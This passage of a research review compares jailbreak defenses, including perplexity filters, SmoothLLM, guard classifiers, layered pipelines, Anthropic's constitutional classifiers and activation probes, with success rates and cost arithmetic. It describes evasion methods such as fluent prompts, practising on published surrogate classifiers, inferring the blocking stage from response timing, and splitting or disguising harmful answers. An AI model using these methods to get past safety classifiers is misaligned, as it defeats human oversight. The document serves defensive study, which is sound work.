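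The model has to generate another answer for each additional copy. Robey and colleagues argued that the attacker still bears most of the burden, because a suffix took an hour and a half or more to develop and the defense took about four seconds per prompt. But an attacker can reuse a suffix, while the provider pays for the extra copies on every request. The random changes also make answers less accurate. On a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5 percent of the characters lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 77 to 72 percent and Llama 2's from 77 to 70 percent, even with 20 copies. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a follow-up method that uses rewrites that preserve the meaning instead of random typos, and it achieved a better balance between security and quality.

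### Fluent attacks

One way of searching for jailbreaks produces gibberish, but an attack can work without it. Robey and colleagues compared the defenses on suffixes and on fluent prompts written by another language model. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| Suffixes | Perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
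| Suffixes | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fluent prompts | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| Fluent prompts | Perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| Fluent prompts | SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM both almost eliminate the suffix attacks. Against fluent prompts, the filter doesn't lower the success rate on Vicuna and barely lowers it on GPT-4. It does block most of the fluent prompts that worked on GPT-3.5, so those must have had higher perplexity than any of the plain requests used to set the threshold. SmoothLLM roughly halves the success rate of fluent prompts on Vicuna and GPT-4, but GPT-4 still answers a quarter of the requests.

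Perplexity filters miss fluent prompts, which is a serious gap in a defense against transferred attacks because persona-style prompts, which are fluent, transfer much better than more artificial ones. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* reports that by 2024 many jailbreaking methods kept their text fluent, and that perplexity filters were common enough in research that passing one had become a de facto requirement for an attack.

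Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini gave similar results (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The tests used malicious instructions hidden in material that the model retrieves for a user, such as an email. This differs from jailbreaking, but the filter still has to detect the attacker's text. When the filter's threshold was set to block 1 percent of harmless material, the best attack on Gemini 2.0 still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Of their three attacks, the researchers expected the filter to help only against the one that produced gibberish.

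They also published a rare comparison of direct and transferred versions of that attack. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the filter detected 68 percent of the attacks developed directly on the model and 90 percent of those developed on Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model, even though the filter was slightly stricter in the direct test. This hints that a perplexity filter can catch a larger share of transferred gibberish than of direct gibberish. But the figures cover only one attack method, and they count detections rather than successful attacks, so they don't measure how much the filter reduced either success rate.

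Two studies from 2026 are no more encouraging. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested whether perplexity could identify documents planted to sabotage systems that look up information before answering. On one set of general questions, a planted document had higher perplexity than a genuine one only 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. On financial questions the figure was only 20 percent, because the planted text was more fluent than real financial writing. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 defenses, including a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM, against five kinds of suffix attack on three open models. Attacks succeeded 53 percent of the time with no defense. The best defense that didn't need a separate guard model reduced this to an average of 10 percent, so neither the filter nor SmoothLLM can have done better than that. The near-zero rates of 2023 evidently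 don't extend to the full range of later suffix attacks.

### Use by closed providers

None of these studies reports that a provider runs a perplexity filter on a public service. Shi and colleagues mention that the public version of Gemini has additional guardrails around the model, but don't say that a perplexity filter is one of them. The filter that apparently guarded Claude's chat page in 2023 could have been any kind.

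A filter might still be worth running because, as Shi and colleagues note, the model already calculates the probabilities the filter needs, so the extra computation can be close to zero. Paraphrasing, by contrast, delays every response because it has to finish before the model can start its answer.

Jain and colleagues suggested that high perplexity should trigger further checks rather than refusal. A provider could paraphrase only the flagged prompts, or count flags to find accounts that repeatedly send high-perplexity text. If the filter flags 9 percent of harmless prompts and paraphrasing lowers the quality of those answers by 10 percent, the average loss across all harmless prompts is under 1 percent. Fluent jailbreaks would not be flagged, so stopping them requires a check on what the prompt asks for, such as a trained classifier.

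## Separate classifiers that the attacker has no copy of

A classifier trained to recognize harmful content can catch the fluent jailbreaks that perplexity filters miss. Attackers have no copy of a provider's private classifier to practice on, but they can download classifiers published by other companies, which may be similar enough to serve as surrogates.

### How a guarded system works

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, treat safeguards as a wrapper around a model. A request to the guarded system goes through four steps:

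1. An input classifier gives the prompt a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the prompt looks more harmful.
2. If the score reaches the input threshold, the system blocks the prompt. Otherwise, the model answers it.
3. An output classifier scores the answer in the same way.
4. If this score reaches the output threshold, the system withholds the answer. Otherwise, the user receives it unchanged.

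In symbols, the user receives the model's answer m(q) to a prompt q only if

f_in(q) < t_in and f_out(m(q)) < t_out,

where f_in and f_out are the two scores and t_in and t_out are the thresholds. If both thresholds are 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.2 reaches the model, but the user gets nothing if the answer then scores 0.7. Lowering either threshold blocks more attacks and also more harmless requests. The model's refusal training still applies in step 2, so a jailbreak has to get past three defenses.

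An input classifier can stop a harmful request before the model responds. An output classifier lets the model respond to a risky prompt and blocks the response only if it is harmful. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the documentation for an open-weight classifier that can do either job, reports that in some internal tests input filtering reduced unsafe answers more than output filtering, but also caused more refusals.

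### Why success on a bare model proves little

If a prompt works on a surrogate model with no filters, it can make a model comply. A classifier only has to label the request, not carry it out. A role-play prompt that leads a model to explain how to build a weapon still mentions the weapon, so a classifier may flag it.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran an automated search for fluent jailbreaks, one for each of 100 harmful requests, on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna with no safeguard present. The resulting prompts worked 76 percent of the time on the bare model, and 1 percent of the time when an 8-billion-parameter guard model checked the prompts and answers.

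The researchers then let the search test its candidates on the guard model. Over three runs, the success rate was about 3 percent, compared with 74 percent without the guard. The guard cut both success rates by more than 95 percent, so its value in this test didn't depend on secrecy. But a second method, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, succeeded 19 percent of the time against the same guard.

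In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with well-known jailbreak methods, 417 harmful requests and six filters. They counted an attempt as passing a filter if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model from OpenAI.

| Attack | Success on the model alone | Passes OpenAI's moderation filter | Passes Llama Guard | Passes o3 |
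|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts tuned to the model | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 66% | 38% | 21% | 1% |
| Request disguised as a coding task | 54% | 47% | 21% | 1% |

The attack that worked best on the bare model never passed any of these three filters. The pass rates in the last three columns include attempts that the model itself refused, so the complete attack would succeed less often than those rates suggest. With the coding disguise, OpenAI's filter flagged 1 percent of the prompts but 53 percent of the answers, which shows why providers check both.

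The best filter was o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI that the researchers asked to judge the text. But it flagged 14 percent of harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, compared with 6 percent for Llama Guard, and took more than 200 times as long. Another filter, PromptGuard, caught nearly every attack but flagged every harmless request too. Xin and colleagues concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. That conclusion applies to attacks developed without the filter in mind, including most attacks from a bare surrogate.

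### Filters that share weaknesses

Providers often use several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this approach, called defense in depth, as having multiple protections so that a system can stay safe even if some fail. An extra filter helps less if it misses the same attacks as the others.

Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer from the model half the time, and an input filter and an output filter each miss it one time in ten. If these outcomes are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or once in 200 tries. With only one filter, it would succeed once in 20 tries, ten times as often.

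Now suppose the provider built both filters from the same model with similar training examples, and the second filter misses 80 percent of the attacks that the first one misses. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04. The second filter still misses only one attack in ten overall, but it lowers the success rate only from 5 percent to 4 percent. If the filters were independent, it would lower the rate to 0.5 percent.

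Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula. If the filters miss an attack with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ, and multiplying by the model's one-half gives the success rate of the whole attack:

| Attacks missed by the first filter that the second also misses | Correlation ρ | Success rate of the attack |
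|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 0.78 | 4% |
| 100% | 1 | 5% |

When both filters have the same miss rate, a correlation of ρ removes exactly a fraction ρ of the second filter's benefit, so a correlation of 0.78 removes 78 percent.

Research on software and language models gives some reason to expect shared weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. People with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same hard places. Later researchers found the same pattern in programs written by different AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one of its benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer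 60 percent of the time on average. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so better classifiers won't necessarily fail more independently.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the idea directly on safeguards by attacking six weaker ones together, without the guard model. The best of the six alone let attacks succeed on 65 percent of requests. When the researchers attacked each safeguard separately, 47 percent of requests got past all six, so a provider might have expected that rate from the combination. The actual rate was 57 percent, so more than half of the expected improvement did not occur. Much of the correlation between safeguards came from the requests, because some harmful answers were easy to get from Vicuna whichever safeguard was present. Choosing filters with different designs would not remove that source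 of correlation.

Extra layers also block more harmless requests. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model lowered the attack's success rate from 3 percent to 2 percent, but it raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts on sensitive topics from 26 percent to 83 percent.

Giving the filters different information can reduce shared failures. McKenzie and colleagues hid the prompt from their output classifier so that a trick in the prompt couldn't mislead both classifiers. But an answer can be ambiguous without the question, and they expected real systems to include an exchange classifier for such cases.

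### Standard attacks on an open pipeline

McKenzie and colleagues, mainly at FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to test a guarded system that other researchers could inspect. They followed the general design of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers but used open-weight models. The 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 answered requests, and a smaller model checked the prompts and answers.

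The researchers compared six models in the checking role. Four, including Llama Guard 4 and Google's ShieldGemma, were already fine-tuned as safety classifiers. The other two were ordinary chat models, Gemma 2 and a smaller Qwen3, which the researchers turned into classifiers with a prompt. In the prompt, they explained what counts as dangerous, gave a few worked examples and asked for a yes or no. The score came from the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers.

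To compare the classifiers fairly, the researchers set the thresholds so that each pipeline blocked 15 percent of a set of 4,000 harmless requests. The Gemma 2 pipeline therefore blocked any prompt that scored above about 0.05 and any answer that scored above about 0.01. The harmless set included questions that language models often refuse by mistake, so the pipeline might block less than 15 percent of ordinary traffic. Still, the researchers' summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), says 15 percent is far more than a practical system could tolerate, so the test favors the defender.

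The standard attacks came from earlier research and were not designed for guarded systems. The attacker had 40 to 1,000 tries at each request, depending on the attack. An attack succeeded on a request if at least one answer was harmful and the judge gave that answer the highest marks for being specific and convincing. ClearHarm is a set of requests, mostly about weapons, that have no plausible harmless purpose. StrongREJECT is a broader set of 313 requests.

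| Requests | Attack | No filters | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma | Prompted Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm | Persuasive rephrasing | 99% | 84% | 13% | 0% |
| ClearHarm | Rewriting inside another task | 100% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| ClearHarm | Random changes to the text | 62% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | Persuasive rephrasing | 65% | 57% | 24% | 12% |
| StrongREJECT | Rewriting inside another task | 76% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
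| StrongREJECT | Random changes to the text | 25% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The prompted Gemma 2 stopped every standard attack on ClearHarm. It did better than ShieldGemma in every row, which is surprising because Google made ShieldGemma by fine-tuning the same Gemma 2 model for safety classification. This may be partly because the researchers wrote their prompt with dangerous information in mind, while ShieldGemma applies Google's more general policy. The 12 percent on StrongREJECT is probably because many of the requests have both harmful and legitimate uses, so persuasive rephrasing can make them look harmless.

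Other comparisons partly support the result. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that general models detected misuse better than specialized filters. A larger evaluation, *BELLS-O* (2026), found the same for jailbreaks, but in ordinary content moderation specialized classifiers matched the best general models and responded faster. A provider worried about jailbreaks therefore has some reason to use a capable general model as its classifier, at least for prompts that a faster classifier flags.

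The standard attacks made the pipeline look safer than it was. McKenzie and colleagues built an attack specifically for guarded systems. It succeeded on 71 percent of ClearHarm requests when they could query the pipeline, and on 33 percent when they transferred it from another pipeline.

Persuasive rephrasing succeeded 99 percent of the time without filters. Compared with that rate, the pipeline reduced success by about two-thirds for the transferred attack, to 33 percent, and by just over a quarter for the direct attack, to 71 percent. This suggests that keeping the classifiers out of attackers' reach gives some protection against transfer in particular. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers put much more computation into the direct attack, and the 71 percent is for the best of four versions. They also used the target's own classifiers to choose which attacks to transfer,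 so an attacker with no access to them might have done worse than 33 percent.

### Making a private classifier harder to imitate

McKenzie and colleagues advise providers to tightly control access to their classifiers and to avoid exposing close relatives of them. A provider can expose a relative through an open-weight release or a moderation API, a service that labels text for other developers. An attacker can use such an API to test text on the classifier without having to get anything past the main model.

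They also recommend making the private classifier meaningfully different from any model that an attacker could use in its place. A provider can fine-tune it on proprietary data or start from a pretrained model that isn't public. They didn't compare the two approaches. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, a new pretraining run mattered more than repeated safety training, which favors starting from a private pretrained model. But that experiment didn't involve classifiers or new safety-training examples, so proprietary data might help more than the result suggests.

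Neither step guarantees that attacks won't transfer. McKenzie and colleagues developed attacks against a pipeline whose classifiers used Qwen3 with a simple prompt, and 33 percent of them also worked on a target whose classifiers used Gemma 2, a different developer's model, with a longer prompt. A classifier with private training data might have done better, but they didn't test one.

Their other main recommendation is to make all refusals look alike. If an attacker can tell whether the input classifier, the model or the output classifier blocked a request, they can work on one safeguard at a time. The 71 percent attack depended on this information. When the researchers wrote the paper, the API for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 showed which component had blocked a request, and users of OpenAI's GPT-5 could infer it.

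Even if every refusal uses the same words, an attacker can tell which stage blocked a request from the response time, because a block at the input stage comes back faster than one at the output stage. McKenzie and colleagues suggest having the main model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request, and running the request through every stage even after an early one has flagged it. These measures use computation on requests that the provider has already decided not to answer, and make it harder for legitimate users to find out why a request failed. Uniform refusals mainly hinder direct attacks, since an attacker who develops everything on a surrogate doesn't need to learn from the target's refusals.

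### Reading the answer as it is generated

The output classifier in the STACK pipeline read each answer only after the model had finished it. Many chat services show the answer as the model writes it, so a provider may prefer a streaming classifier, which scores the text as it arrives. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that receives the prompt at the same time as the main model, then receives each new token the model generates. The system can stop the answer as soon as the classifier labels a token unsafe.

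The transferred STACK attack would not have worked on a streaming classifier. The part that misled the output classifier took effect only at the end of the answer, after the harmful content. A classifier that reads the whole answer at once takes the end into account when it scores the rest, but a streaming classifier would have reached the harmful content first and stopped the answer there. The researchers tried to transfer a version that avoided this problem, but couldn't get it to work well.

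This result is useful for providers, although it concerns one attack and others may not have the same weakness. With streaming, the user may see the beginning of an answer before the classifier is confident enough to stop it. A provider can avoid this leak by waiting for the full answer before showing any of it, but then every user has to wait.

### Published classifiers as surrogates

Developers who can't build their own classifiers benefit from open-weight ones. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions, takes a written policy as input along with the text to classify. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this lets developers change their rules without retraining the model. A gaming forum, for example, could use it to find posts about cheating.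 OpenAI also released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

Publishing a classifier also lets outsiders find its weaknesses. McKenzie and colleagues could show that Llama Guard 4 let through 84 percent of ClearHarm requests under one attack because anyone can run it. Meta reports that in its own internal tests, the classifier caught 69 percent of unsafe answers in English and wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught an average of 43 percent and wrongly flagged 3 percent. Meta also warns that adversarial attacks may get past it. When a classifier is private, customers usually have to rely on the provider for this kind of information.

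The disadvantage of a published classifier is that attackers can practice on it. If a closed provider uses Llama Guard 4 unchanged, an attacker can download an exact copy of the filter and test prompts on it without the provider's knowledge. If the provider uses a private classifier instead, the attacker can only practice on a published substitute, and prompts that get past the substitute will work only if the private classifier makes the same mistakes. Substitutes are now available for several designs. Qwen3Guard includes an open streaming classifier, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a family of open input classifiers that follow a written constitution, as Anthropic's private ones do.

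OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight implementation of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, a classifier it uses internally. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers like those in its public Moderation API first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. Both stages therefore resemble classifiers available to the public, a similarity that McKenzie and colleagues advise against.

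How much a public version of a classifier helps an attacker depends on whether it fails on the same texts as the private version. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger open model judged 46.3 percent of test items correctly under every one of several policies, compared with 52.2 percent for the private Safety Reasoner. Classifiers with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes, and OpenAI didn't report whether attacks on one work on the other. The provider can also keep its policy private when the model is public, but the STACK transfer succeeded between classifiers with different instructions, so a secret policy may not protect much on its own.

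A provider can also retrain a private classifier after attackers break it, while copies of a published one stay in circulation. McKenzie and colleagues recommend strictly separating the classifiers that a provider uses in production from those available to the public. A company can follow this advice and still publish a classifier, as long as it protects its own service with one that has different training data and a different base model. Outside tests of the published classifier would then reveal less about how secure the company's own service is.

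## Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with private classifiers, and has published how it trains them and what happened when it paid people to break them. The classifiers cover a narrow range of subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after their "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what content to allow and what to block.

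### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. Its sample constitution for chemical weapons permits, for example, explaining the properties of household chemicals and teaching high-school chemistry, but restricts acquiring, purifying or scaling up the production of dangerous chemicals. The list of permitted content keeps the classifier from learning to block all chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

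Anthropic turns the rules into classifiers in five steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that span the permitted and restricted categories, then writes answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. The developers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, which join the training data.
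4. The developers add harmless requests and answers from contractors, to reduce false positives.
5. They fine-tune language models on the whole collection, which produces an input classifier and an output classifier.

When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new training data without first collecting real attacks.

The output classifier is a streaming one that estimates, at each token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system can't take back a decision to stop, so only the highest estimate so far matters in use. Training directly on the highest estimate was unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token per answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved to it gradually:

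p = (1 − ω) × (estimate at this token) + ω × (highest estimate so far)

The weight ω starts at 0, so the classifier first learns from every token, and rises to 1 during training.

### The first generation under attack

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, or try to break it to find its weaknesses, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to get it to answer ten questions about weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant one that got all ten answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A language model scored each answer against a checklist drawn from the unguarded model's answers.

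Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at more than 3,000 hours, with a central estimate of 4,720. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none met the standard for a universal jailbreak. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions. One report at first seemed to contain answers to all ten, but only because a bug let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

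The prototype was far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation, covered only chemical weapons and had a longer list of permitted content. In an automated test, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It increased computation by 23.7 percent and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. The red-teamers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype and did not attack this later version, though summaries often cite the 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points together.

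Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts to see how much each safeguard contributed. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of them. The rate fell to 14 percent with refusal training, to 2 percent when the input classifier was added, and to 0.5 percent when the output classifier was added as well. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the classifiers. The starting rate was low because many participants had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers were no longer harmful.

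In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, on which 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours. Four participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It noted that participants, unlike real attackers, had an automatic grader that showed when an answer was detailed enough, and that it had left the classifiers unchanged all week.

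The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic defends the focus by arguing that building a weapon takes many steps and that a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting one at all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. But the model treats the steps as independent, and Willison's objection holds for a person who already knows most of the process, because that person may need only one or two answers.

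### Judging the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that further testing at Anthropic exposed two weaknesses in the older design. Some attackers divided harmful content into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only to someone who had also read the prompt. The input classifier checked only the prompt and the output classifier checked only the answer, so neither could evaluate the two together.

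These attacks also make the model's answers less accurate, because a model that has to decode and disguise text does worse at the task itself. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one such attack and to 49 percent under another. The researchers found the difference between the two worrying, since it suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy even less.

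Their remedy was an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then the answer together with the prompt, in small batches of tokens as the model generates them. Anthropic's existing input classifier did this well without special training. Using it increased the safeguards' compute by about 50 percent because a larger model now had to process every answer.

STACK hid the prompt from its output classifier so that a trick in the prompt couldn't mislead both the input and output filters. An exchange classifier gives up that protection so that it can judge the response in context. Anthropic's red-teaming suggests the tradeoff was worthwhile for attacks that disguise the answer, although STACK tested a different system with different attacks.

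### The arithmetic of a cascade

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. In a cascade, a first stage that uses little computation screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better second stage. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user, so the first stage can have a much lower threshold for flagging than a classifier that works alone.

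If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a fraction e of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

Anthropic's first cascade used a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as its second stage and a model about a third the price as its first. About 10 percent of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 0.333 units of that, or 77 percent, so making the second stage cheaper would save little.

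| Design | First stage | Share escalated | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage reads everything | None | 100% | 1 |
| Small classifier first | 0.333 | 10% | 0.433 |
| Probe first | Close to 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

The last row shows Anthropic's final design, which replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. It uses about one-eighth as much compute as the first cascade by this calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same ratio.

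A cascade has a weakness that the cost formula leaves out. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage misses a fraction m₁ of attacks and the second misses a fraction m₂ of those it receives, the whole system misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂.

If the first stage misses 2 percent of attacks and the second misses 5 percent of those it receives, the two together miss 6.9 percent, which is worse than the second stage alone. Anthropic limited this loss by setting the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its past red-teaming examples. This works as long as new attacks resemble the old ones.

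### Linear probes with smoothed scores

At each token, a linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w·a + b

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights the probe learned in training, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the score into a probability of harm. The main model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

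Scores for single tokens are erratic, and one false spike would be enough to stop an answer, so the researchers averaged the score over the last 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the high-scoring token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9 percent, but the average score, (15 × −4 + 8)/16 = −3.25, gives less than 4 percent. Harmful passages usually span many tokens, so their average stays high. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

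A second change affects what the probe learns from each token. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If two exchanges share their first hundred words and only one then turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50 percent estimate throughout the shared part, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's contribution by the exponential of its smoothed score, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 403 times (e⁶) as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can then rate the beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty, but it receives a large penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

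The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 past red-teaming exchanges from people whose work was not in the training data. It missed about 1.4 percent of attacks, nearly matching the Haiku 4.5 classifier and outperforming the smaller one, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

The probe and the Haiku classifier did better together than either did alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so each caught some attacks that the other missed, as the research on layered filters would predict. In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe reads every exchange and escalates 5.5 percent of them. The system then decides by a weighted average of the two scores:

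final score = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score)

### Results of the second round of red-teaming

Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The "old design" is their own version of the first-generation system, with separate input and output classifiers.

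| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Per 100,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system's figures come from an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. It uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, which used the most of the four, and about 29 times less than the old design. In a 2026 summary, Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1 percent to the compute needed to run the main model, compared with 23.7 percent for the first generation.

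The vulnerability counts are small enough that chance could explain some of the differences. If the old design and the exchange classifier were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of their 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the old design, a gap that large would arise by chance between 4 and 5 percent of the time. We have no real evidence that the final system is harder to break than the first cascade, because at the cascade's rate, the final system's 198,000 queries would have turned up only one or two vulnerabilities.

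Anthropic also changed the conditions between rounds. For the two later systems, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their scoring checklists, which should have helped the attackers. But it paid less for attacks that worked on only some of the questions, so participants had less reason to submit attacks that count as high-risk but not universal.

A universal jailbreak here had to answer all eight questions at half detail. Participants found four against the old design, which took an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none against the first cascade or the final system. However, according to a footnote, experts working outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the final system should be read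 with the same caution, particularly because it received only about a third as many queries as the cascade.

Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate on a month of real traffic in December 2025, without letting the classifiers block anything. They flagged one query in 2,000. In its summary, Anthropic reports this as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percentage points of the earlier chemical-weapons version. Compared with the old design in the table, which refused 0.073 percent of queries, the drop is about a third. The exchange classifier and first cascade both had lower refusal rates than the final system.

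An average over all traffic can also hide heavy blocking in a few fields. The probe's extra false alarms on scientific requests would mostly affect scientists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update to a later model cut biology-related interventions by about 85 percent, so these interventions had evidently been common before the update.

Anthropic designed the system, chose the questions, set the rewards and graded the answers. It also withheld some details for security reasons. Outside groups, including the UK and US government AI institutes, tested various versions, but the figures in the table are Anthropic's own. They cover only weapons questions and don't measure how the system would handle fraud or other harms for which nobody wrote a constitution.

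### Similar systems at OpenAI and Google

In July 2026, OpenAI began using classifiers that read a model's activations. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company added them to two of its three new models, Sol and Terra, for sensitive subjects. In the next model, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the system pauses an answer if the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, and a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. This avoids both usual drawbacks of streaming, since the user doesn't see a harmful beginning and has to wait only when something looks suspicious.

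OpenAI also runs its two-stage check, topic classifiers followed by a safety reasoner, on all conversations with Astra. The first stage detects biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, using both classifiers that read activations and older classifiers. A flag from any of them triggers the second stage. Because the first stage screens for topic, whereas Anthropic's screens for harm, a biologist's innocent question will usually reach OpenAI's second stage. A classifier that reads only the text might miss a disguised biology question. Reading activations could help, because the model has to work out the real subject before it can answer.

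Google's published work concentrates on cybersecurity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes research that led Google to deploy probes in its public Gemini models. These probes classify only the prompt. They performed about as well as a full language model used as a classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole text, so a short harmful passage barely changes the result in a long document. A plain perplexity filter can miss a suffix for the same reason. Suppose 50 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 10 and the rest score −1. The average is about −0.9, which looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues tried several probes that use the highest score instead of the average. The one they selected uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens,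 which also makes it less sensitive to a single high-scoring token.

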